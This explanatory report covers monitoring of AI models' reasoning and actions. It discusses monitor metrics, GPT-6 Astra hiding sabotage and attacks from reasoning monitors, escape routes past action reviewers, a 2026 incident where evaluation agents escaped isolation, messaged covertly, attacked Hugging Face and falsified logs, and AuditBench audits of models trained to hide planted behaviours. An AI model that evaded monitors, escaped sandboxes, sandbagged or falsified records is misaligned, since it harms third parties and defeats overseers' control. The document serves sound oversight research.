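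Multiplying the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by flagging everything, but it also treats missed detections and false alarms as interchangeable. A monitor with a true-positive rate of 95% and a true-negative rate of 99% scores 0.94, and so does a monitor with those rates reversed. On the million actions from the earlier example, the first would raise about 10,000 false alarms and the second about 50,000.

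A single run of an intervention test can't show whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint, so testers have to compare many runs with and without it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a score that combines the true-positive rate with the geometric mean of two true-negative rates, one from runs without the hint and one from runs with it. This score penalizes a monitor that attributes every hinted answer to the hint.

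OpenAI repeated the tests on newer models and confirmed two of Guan and colleagues' findings. Monitorability generally improved as models wrote longer chains of thought, and monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could see only the model's actions.

Xiong and colleagues report that Guan and colleagues also found that monitorability often rises early in reinforcement learning, when a model practises tasks and earns rewards for correct answers, but that the gains tend to level off or reverse. Xiong and colleagues examined this in two small open models. In the first 300 training steps, the monitorability score, g-mean², rose by between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a gain of 0.09 to a loss of 0.04. Data that taught the models to follow instructions helped most, while training one of the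 models only on science made it harder to monitor on code. Monitorability had no consistent relation to ability. The gains seemed to come mainly from narrower, more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt, rather than from answers depending more on the written reasoning. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning has become more faithful.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

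In the system card for Astra, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It ran Guan and colleagues' test suite, with some newer tests added, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths. Astra was also generally harder to monitor when the monitor was given everything, as in OpenAI's live system. The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol only when it was given actions alone.

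Most of the fall occurred because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in a sabotage test, in coding tasks that the model could not solve honestly, and in health questions with missing evidence. It remained for destructive actions and for health questions in which the patient offers an opinion. There Astra's answers shifted with the testers' change, but its reasoning presented the conclusion as reached independently.

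Matching chains by length helps to explain the fall, but an operator has to work with the reasoning a model actually writes. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every test. Wording also mattered, because in the impossible coding tasks Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way round the constraint. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor can miss a euphemism whether or not it is deliberate.

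Astra's better scores for action-only monitoring partly reflect real openness, because its final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In the sabotage test, however, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully.

Some of the individual comparisons are unreliable because they rest on few positive cases. OpenAI excluded an outcome test only if it had fewer than three positive cases, and even with three, the true-positive rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The overall pattern across tests and lengths is better evidence than any single setting.

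The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra needs written reasoning to solve competition mathematics problems. Without a chain of thought, Astra could solve half of the problems at a difficulty that the institute estimated would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if its training data included some of the problems. It also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases, although people could still generally follow it. These results show some deterioration in the first two of Davies and Bearman's conditions.

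### Control over the reasoning

A model that can control its chain of thought could, in principle, write reasoning that would satisfy a monitor. Researchers measure this controllability by giving the model a problem and an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. A low score suggests that the model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning.

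OpenAI confirms the widely repeated figures: Astra obeyed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures apply only to chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so a model that writes less will look more controllable in a simple average. The UK AI Security Institute got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol in its own test. Both sets of results show that control rose sharply, but neither percentage for Astra is a general property of the model.

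*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared twelve models and found that "controllability" covers at least two abilities. Models that were good at one task that involved adding material to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be good at others of that kind (average correlation 0.61). They were, if anything, slightly worse at leaving things out (average correlation −0.29). Skill at adding material or changing style mostly went with higher monitorability, while skill at leaving things out often went with lower monitorability. A model that can omit a topic is a greater concern for monitoring than one that can write in capitals, and an average over both kinds of task can hide the difference.

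Low scores can also be misleading. Van Deventer and colleagues raised some models' average compliance by 34 to 41 percentage points without retraining them, so part of the apparent inability had been habit. OpenAI says Astra's increase was consistent across all eight types of instruction, including avoiding keywords. The increase therefore can't be only a matter of style.

### When Astra had reason to hide

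Controllability shows what a model might be able to do. OpenAI also measured whether Astra could get harmful actions past a monitor, and the results depended heavily on what the monitor had access to.

In one set of tests, Astra was told to carry out sabotage in a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems and keep it hidden. It was substantially better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions missed almost nothing, but OpenAI had set it to catch as much as possible and allowed it to raise many false alarms. OpenAI's production system has to sort alerts by urgency, and it sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage the top priority that calls in the security team. A lower-priority alert may be reviewed too late to stop an irreversible action.

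In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. When nobody mentioned monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When Astra learned that such a monitor was present, the share caught fell substantially. Nobody had asked Astra to conceal anything, so this result is harder to dismiss as obedience. Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks came with no reasoning at all. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every successful attack. Separately, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming in tests.

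During ordinary coding work, OpenAI gave Astra secret mathematics problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI infers that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, so the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning.

This limit may constrain a model less than it seems to, because a task can require written reasoning that isn't incriminating. A payment agent planning a fraud might benefit from writing down account balances, due dates and approval limits, which it would also write down in honest work. The mathematics test does not cover that case, because any mention of an unrelated problem gave Astra away.

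In its safety overview, OpenAI stresses that its findings on monitorability come largely from adversarial evaluations, in which it instructs the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The caveat is fair for the sabotage results, which show what Astra can do when instructed but are little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. It does not explain the lower scores on the standard suite, where nobody gave the model a reason to hide. It applies only partly to the decoy experiment, because in the version described above Astra was told to attack but not to conceal anything. The UK AI Security Institute did not test evasion and makes no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

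### Looped models

Press reports have suggested that Astra uses a looped architecture, but according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this. A looped model passes its data through the same layers several times before producing each token. If it has *L* layers and runs through all of them *T* times, its effective depth is *L* × *T*. More depth allows more computation between one token and the next, so in theory the model has less need to write down its steps.

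Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested this on two small open models, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, whose number of loops can be changed after training. The larger model has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192. The researchers also ran both models with six and eight loops, on eight kinds of task. Each question came with a cue, which in most tasks was the correct answer presented as the user's guess. In the stress tests, they instructed the models to conceal the cue's influence.

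Their score allows for the fact that a model may not have needed the cue. Let *q*₁ be the share of runs that succeed with the cue and *q*₀ the share that succeed without it. At least a fraction *R* of the successes with the cue must be due to it, and the score compares that fraction with the share *z* of those successes that the monitor attributes to the cue:

$$R = \frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_1}, \qquad \text{score} = \min\left(\frac{z}{R},\, 1\right)$$

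If a model succeeds 50% of the time without the cue and 80% with it, *R* is 0.375. A monitor that attributes 30% of the successes to the cue then scores 0.8. Unlike g-mean², this score does not penalize false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every success to the cue would get the maximum score.

When the smaller model was told to conceal the cue, its monitorability score on logic problems fell from 77.9% at four loops to 41.8% at eight. On science questions it fell from 40.8% to 23.6%, and on engineering questions from 54.4% to 43.6%. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Wang and colleagues checked whether worse performance or shorter output could explain the change in monitorability, and found no significant correlation with either. In the examples they read, the four-loop models tended to rely openly on the user's guess, while models with more loops more often treated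 it as an independent check or did not mention it.

They then compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When instructed to conceal, the looped model scored 78.8% on average, and the ordinary models ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. This comparison is weaker because the models also differ in training data and ability, but it gives no sign that looping by itself makes a model hard to monitor.

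The study shows that extra loops can reduce monitorability in some conditions, but it does not show that they did so in Astra. The Ouro models are tiny compared with Astra, and six or eight loops exceeded their default setting. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct training pressure on the chain of thought. It found that control increased during reinforcement learning and that this increase is correlated with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, but it is still investigating the cause. Outsiders cannot check these statements without access to the architecture, which is why Davies and Bearman included it among their indicators.

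### What the developers disclose

Davies and Bearman compared the public disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with their five indicators and found that no company fully reports all five. Each received a full mark for reporting how much the reasoning improves detection and partial marks for the other four. A partial mark usually means that the company reported on one method or subject area, published the result only in a research paper, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one company has reported each indicator. That is true only if partial reports count, because the companies fully report only one of the five.

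The two other companies describe milder changes than OpenAI does. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview when testers used the most effective prompt. Its automated audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, but that its reasoning remains legible and informative. After adjusting for length, the company found that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It does not systematically include faithfulness tests in its safety reports.

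Neither rival company reports a jump in control like Astra's for its models of the same period, which hints that greater capability alone did not cause Astra's jump. This evidence is weak because the companies use different tests and baselines, and because a model whose predecessor already controlled its reasoning well has less room to rise. For the same reasons, these disclosures do not support ranking the three companies' models by monitorability.

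Outside evaluators need access to a model's raw reasoning to check it. Some developers gave the evaluation group METR this access in a pilot assessment, and Google DeepMind says it may grant it where a specific safety question justifies it. Companies have reason to be cautious because competitors could train their own models on the text, which also sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

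An ordinary customer may see much less of the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks. The summaries that do arrive may also be inadequate, since Li and colleagues point out that summarising can remove the hesitation and self-correction that a monitor would use to judge confidence. The published monitorability results could therefore describe text that a company running the payment agent on somebody else's model never sees.

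### The best current tool, for how long?

Davies and Bearman call chain-of-thought monitoring one of the most effective oversight tools for current systems, and the evidence supports this. Monitors that read a model's reasoning have generally outperformed monitors that are given only its actions. OpenAI says its monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running. The possible replacements are less mature. OpenAI is studying monitors that read a model's internal activations and ways to get models to confess misconduct, but it does not yet present either as a substitute.

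The opposing view is that monitoring written reasoning will soon stop working, and much of the argument for this comes from OpenAI. The company says that if future generations show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many forms of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept further degradation beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are well aligned, but the system card gives no figure for the limit.

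The two views are compatible because one concerns the present and the other the next few models. People disagree about whether the decline can be reversed. If it came from particular choices in training or architecture, developers could make different ones. OpenAI is studying whether it can undo the rise in controllability in future runs. If the decline follows from capability, every more capable model will be harder to monitor. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on MonitorBench, the benchmark they used, in which more capable models were less monitorable. Xiong and colleagues found no such regular relation, but their models were far smaller than Astra. One model generation is too little evidence to settle the question, but it shows that a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

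For an operator, the main effect of a decline would be that the absence of an alert is weaker evidence of safety. With the monitor from the earlier example (95% true positives, 1% false positives), the absence of an alert cuts the odds of harm to about a twentieth of what they were. If a new model writes less and the monitor catches only half of its harmful actions, the absence of an alert only halves the odds. An alert would still multiply the odds by 50, so alerts would seem nearly as trustworthy as before. There would be fewer alerts but, as with Astra's 34 flags, the count alone would not show whether behaviour had improved.

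## Monitoring agents in live use

An alert prevents harm only if a person or program stops the agent in time. In a working system, software logs what the agent does, a monitor screens the log, a reviewer decides whether the alert is real, and someone with the authority to stop the agent does so. Each step can fail, and each takes time. If the payment agent sends 40 payments an hour and the steps together take an hour, about 40 more payments go out before it stops.

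### From the log to the alert

A useful log includes each tool call with its inputs and result, what the agent had read, its reasoning where available, and the account whose permissions it used. Companies often keep these records in separate systems. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the agency's 2026 findings on live monitoring, lists fragmented logging among the barriers. Privacy is another, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

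An operator can measure how complete an agent's log is by comparing it with a record the agent doesn't produce. If the bank statement shows 10,000 payments and the agent's log shows 9,700, the log is 97% complete, and the 300 missing payments deserve attention first.

Screening usually starts with fixed rules, such as holding any payment to an account that doesn't match the supplier's record. Rules are fast and predictable, but they catch only faults that somebody anticipated. A language model can look for less obvious problems by reading the whole record and judging whether the agent did what the user wanted. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents this way. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the agents' tool use and reasoning, reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends, and sends suspicious cases to people.

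OpenAI says this monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions in about five months and raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. A small team can handle that volume, about seven alerts a day, but the count alone is weak evidence of the monitor's accuracy.

To measure a monitor's accuracy, the operator needs to know reliably which sessions were really harmful. Employee reports are a poor substitute because they include only what employees noticed. Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions is less biased, but if one session in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 3,000 will probably contain none. A more practical method is to plant known bad cases among live sessions and count how many the monitor flags. This gives a true-positive rate for the planted cases, but not for kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant. OpenAI says it is adding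 tripwires and automated probes to its research systems, partly to test whether its controls work, but its technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives no results from them.

### Classifiers that read internal activations

A monitor can also read the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes inside its layers as it processes each token. The simplest such classifier is a linear probe. Developers run the model on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations at one layer, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. In live use, the probe gives each token a score

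$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the fitted weights, *b* a constant, and *σ* a function that converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed *h*, so the probe adds very little work. It can therefore score every token as the agent runs, while a second language model would have to read the whole session again. It also doesn't depend on the agent writing its intentions down.

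Even a probe that rarely errs on single tokens can often raise false alarms in long sessions. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in a million, and the errors are independent, a harmless session of a million tokens has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. The operator could instead average the scores over the session, but a short harmful passage would barely change the average. Averaging over shorter stretches is a compromise, and the right length depends on how long the harmful passages are.

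If most of the harmful examples used to train a probe concern hacking, the probe may also respond to the subject of computer security rather than to an intention to attack, and it would then flag the security staff's ordinary work. Developers have to refit or at least retest a probe whenever the model changes. A company that rents a model through an API normally can't see the activations, so it has to rely on the vendor to run the probe and report its error rates. OpenAI gives no live error rate for such a classifier in its accounts of the Hugging Face incident.

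### Blocking an action or finding it afterwards

OpenAI's review of internal coding sessions finds misconduct after it has happened. Codex also has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines tool calls before they run if they need elevated permissions. The second model can block a risky call or ask the user to confirm it.

Blocking is the only protection against irreversible actions, such as paying a fraudster or releasing private data. But a blocking monitor has to decide within seconds, before the consequences are visible, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A later review can cover the whole sequence of actions and might reveal, for example, forty small refunds to the same person that each looked reasonable at the time. An operator of a payment agent would need to block doubtful payments in advance and search for patterns afterwards.

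In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged. Catching most dangerous actions is also weak protection against an agent that keeps trying. If a monitor has an independent 90% chance of blocking each attempt and the agent makes 15 attempts, there is a 79% chance that at least one gets through. The system should therefore pause the agent when it blocks an action, rather than just return an error message.

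A reviewer that examines only calls for additional permissions has another weakness. The agents in the incident set up their main message board using only the minimal permissions they needed to install software packages, so such a reviewer might never have looked at those messages.

### Escalation, review and stopping

Once an alert reaches a queue, the number of reviewers affects how long the agent keeps running. Take a single reviewer, with alerts arriving at random and reviews that vary in length around an average of *m* minutes. Under the standard queueing model, the average wait before a review begins is

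$$W = \frac{u}{1-u}\,m$$

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time already in use. With five-minute reviews, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time leaves alerts waiting 20 minutes on average. At 95% the wait is 95 minutes. The 840 hours of review in the earlier example would come to about 28 hours a day if the agent performed its million actions in a month. One clerk would never catch up. Ranking alerts by severity shortens the wait for serious cases only if the monitor ranks them correctly, which OpenAI's did not always do with Astra's sabotage.

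Under time limits OpenAI set out in August 2026, its chain-of-thought monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of identifying concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule rightly requires a pause when responders are uncertain. Even if these targets are met, though, up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause. OpenAI has not published how often it meets them. It is working on a system that would stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

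Stopping an agent can involve more than ending its process. A payment agent, for example, may have scheduled transfers for the next morning, or given another program a password that still works. The operator then has to cancel those transfers, revoke the password and find out which tasks the agent left half finished. Regular drills would measure the time from a test alert to a confirmed stop, which is the most important figure here.

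### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they found a way to leave messages on Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages. They then used flaws in the same server to get online.

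Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

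OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards against dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the company already used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its main training runs and on a significant majority of its internal coding-agent use. It did not run them on these evaluations. Ordinary security tools were working, however, and they and OpenAI's staff noticed several signs of trouble:

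| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
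| 5 July | After Artifactory failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed shared credentials and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory accounts | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

The June alert is the most informative of these for designing a monitoring system. The tool detected real misconduct, and the responders correctly identified its source but then let the run continue. A more accurate detector would not have changed that decision, but a rule requiring a pause might have.

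The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that one internal team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet. This points to a failure of escalation rather than detection. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, but the next alert in OpenAI's timeline did not come until eleven and a half days later. By then Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it. Agents remained active for nearly five hours after the 19 July alert. In that time they gained control of a computing cluster and read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert.

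### Would the missing monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Davies and Bearman report this as "would likely have caught", but OpenAI did not qualify its claim that way.

The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, which it called "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI also says its monitors were very effective when it tested them on records of the incident.

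That test was easier than live detection would have been. OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to improve its monitor's ability to find this type of behaviour, but it doesn't say whether the system it tested includes those improvements. If it does, the result is closer to a test on training examples than to evidence about the next incident. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate, and a monitor that flagged a large share of ordinary evaluations would have caught this one too. Finally, paging the security team does not in itself stop the behaviour, as the June alert showed.

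Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection because detecting misconduct in one agent's record is different from raising useful alerts across millions. The distinction is right, but his conclusion is too strong. OpenAI's experience with its coding agents suggests that it can keep the number of alerts manageable across millions of sessions, although nobody outside the company knows how much the monitor misses. The incident is not evidence that such monitoring fails at scale, because OpenAI had not switched it on. Monitoring would also offer less protection if models continue to write down less of their reasoning.

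METR's investigation neither confirms nor disputes the claim about monitoring. OpenAI and METR had agreed that it would not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's response or its planned remedies, and METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They confirmed the broad account of what the agents did and why, and concluded that about 95% of the agents were instances of an unreleased research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

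METR also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. With that access, investigators could also run the monitor on new cases that were not used to improve it.

METR checked how complete its data were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had produced each one in the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts it had received. It concluded that these agents produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board, but that it had only a little over 90% of that activity because individual transcripts had gaps. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so logs need protection from the agents whose actions they record.

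The investigation gives some idea of how much work human review can require. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits. The AI reviewers made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, the first account of an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was malicious. A company whose reviewers see only an AI-written summary of each alert runs the same risk.

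### Accuracy and coverage

For the ExploitGym agents, the accuracy of OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor made no difference because its coverage of them was zero. If a monitor catches a share *t* of the harmful actions it sees, and a share *c* of all harmful actions takes place where it can see them, it catches

$$c \times t$$

of the total. The share *c* refers to harmful actions, not to all activity. Suppose a monitor with a true-positive rate of 95% covers 90% of an operator's sessions. If harmful actions are spread evenly, it catches 85.5% of them. If four-fifths of them occur in the other 10% of sessions, it catches only 19%. A figure such as "a significant majority of internal coding-agent use" therefore says little about protection, especially when the unmonitored remainder includes agents that are working on hacking tasks without their usual safeguards.

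Since the incident, OpenAI's stated goal has been to monitor all workloads in which a model is connected to tools. The rule it announced in August 2026 is narrower. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it requires chain-of-thought monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that use tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it also covers every other use with tools. The rule would have covered the July evaluations. OpenAI has not said what share of its tool-connected work it now monitors, and outsiders cannot measure it.

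The problem is more basic in companies where office staff build their own agents. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a large aerospace company where the legal department's staff had built an agent that had begun to handle sensitive work. Nobody knew how the department would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, or who would be alerted, when someone asked.

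An agent in live use can deteriorate even if its operators change nothing. The vendor may update the model, a permission may expire, or a document index may go out of date, while the agent keeps producing answers that look normal. Levy and Berger propose giving each agent a named owner, a list of everything it depends on, and a short "readiness contract". For an agent that extracts data from technical documents, the contract might require that the source files are reachable, that test questions return current material, that each tool returns the expected fields, and that the output is complete. Software would check these conditions on a schedule and after every relevant change.

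Levy and Berger's prototype, a customised chatbot, reached the expected verdict in all six scenarios they tried. In the two with insufficient evidence, that verdict was that the agent's condition could not be verified. But Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, and they did not measure detection coverage, false positives or recovery time. The prototype also doesn't run continuously on its own. The ownership rule would be useful even without the software, because any alert needs someone to receive it.

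### What NIST found and what EU law requires

NIST's report on live monitoring, by Rao and colleagues, suggests that these problems are common. The agency held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and with specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and it reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments and extracts from the papers into six categories that match the six questions introduced earlier.

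For the payment agent, functionality monitoring would check that payments are correct, and operational monitoring would check that the service stays available. Human-factors monitoring would cover how clerks work with the agent, security monitoring would look for attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring would check whether the agent follows payment rules. Monitoring of large-scale impacts would cover the agent's effect on suppliers in general.

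The findings are qualitative, so they describe what practitioners found difficult in 2025 but do not measure how often monitors fail. Participants said they lacked standards to monitor against, and some could not build shared tools because each use had its own measures. One complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Without agreed measures or ground truth, two companies can both report that their agents work well and mean different things.

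NIST also lists detecting drift, a gradual decline in performance as conditions change, as a barrier. The payment agent's alert count would not reveal drift reliably, because a new invoice format could cause errors in the monitor as well as the agent. Regular tests on a fixed set of planted cases would detect it more reliably, as long as somebody updates the set when the agent's work changes.

Reporting arrangements were also immature. Participants didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw, or what to do after detecting an anomaly. Incident databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage, so a count of reported incidents is a poor guide to how many occur.

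Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that researchers have neglected them. One gap is how people and AI systems influence each other over time. For example, a clerk who has dismissed fifty false alarms may check the next alarm less carefully and wrongly dismiss it. If the company then uses the clerk's verdicts to adjust the monitor, the monitor could repeat the mistake. Reviewers may also be unable to keep up as a company deploys more agents, and NIST leaves open how to combine automated and human checks.

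The EU AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for high-risk systems, although the duty does not apply yet. It falls on the provider, normally the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 72, the provider must have a written plan for actively and systematically collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. It must use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems.

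Other articles require high-risk systems to record events automatically and let a person interrupt their operation. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and inform the provider of serious incidents. The provider must report such incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them.

Article 72 sets no minimum detection rate, coverage or response time. Some flexibility is sensible because the article requires monitoring in proportion to the risks, but each provider must then choose measures that NIST's participants could not agree on. The reporting deadline has a similar weakness. It depends on when someone becomes aware of the incident, and a provider with poor monitoring may find out late or not at all.

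The duty also covers a different set of uses from those defined here as high-stakes. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring but not paying suppliers, so the duty probably wouldn't apply to the payment agent, however large the payments. It probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face incident either. Küsters points out that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

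## Auditing models for hidden behaviour

Auditors look for faults in a model before it is deployed. Testing auditors is hard because nobody has a list of a real model's faults to check their findings against.

To test whether auditors can find hidden behaviour, researchers train a model to misbehave in one specific way and give it to an auditor who doesn't know what the misbehaviour is. This test is called an auditing game, and the altered model is called a model organism. The approach goes back to a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors in that game discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers.

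People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025 Bricken and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh every time. In February 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach from one model to 56.

### How AuditBench works

The benchmark has 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in narrow circumstances. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

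Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a freely downloadable model, in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictitious model, PRISM-4, showed the behaviour. The researchers then told the model in a short instruction that it was PRISM-4.

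Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made them too easy to audit. The researchers therefore trained them not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the models on example answers that revealed nothing. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used confessions labelled as bad answers, and produced models that confessed less than the SFT models. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

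The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each target model 16 times with each set-up, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

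| What the agent had | Runs in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the chat format and lets the target continue raw text. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with certain words. "Scaffolded" means a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts for the tool and gave the agent all the results at once.

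Petri is an open-source auditing program that Anthropic published in 2025. An auditor model turns short scenarios into long conversations with the target, and a judge model scores them. In this test, Petri held about 318 conversations with each target, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious. Honesty steering shifts the target's activations while it answers, in a direction that researchers derived by comparing honest and dishonest responses.

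### How much depends on the training

The agent's success rate varied greatly between the four kinds of model. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and been trained to hide it with SFT, but in 22.2% on models that had learned it from transcripts and been trained to hide it with KTO. On this last group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

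The best tool, scaffolded text completion, also did much better on document-trained models than on transcript-trained ones. It found 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% in those with KTO. Its overall figure was 58.0%, so its average on transcript-trained models must have been about 31%.

The tool probably reached 58% on the document-trained models because their training data included thousands of pages about their own fault, and text completion prompts a model to produce similar pages. A fault that arose by accident would rarely be described in the training data, so 31% may be a better guide to how the tool would perform in a real audit.

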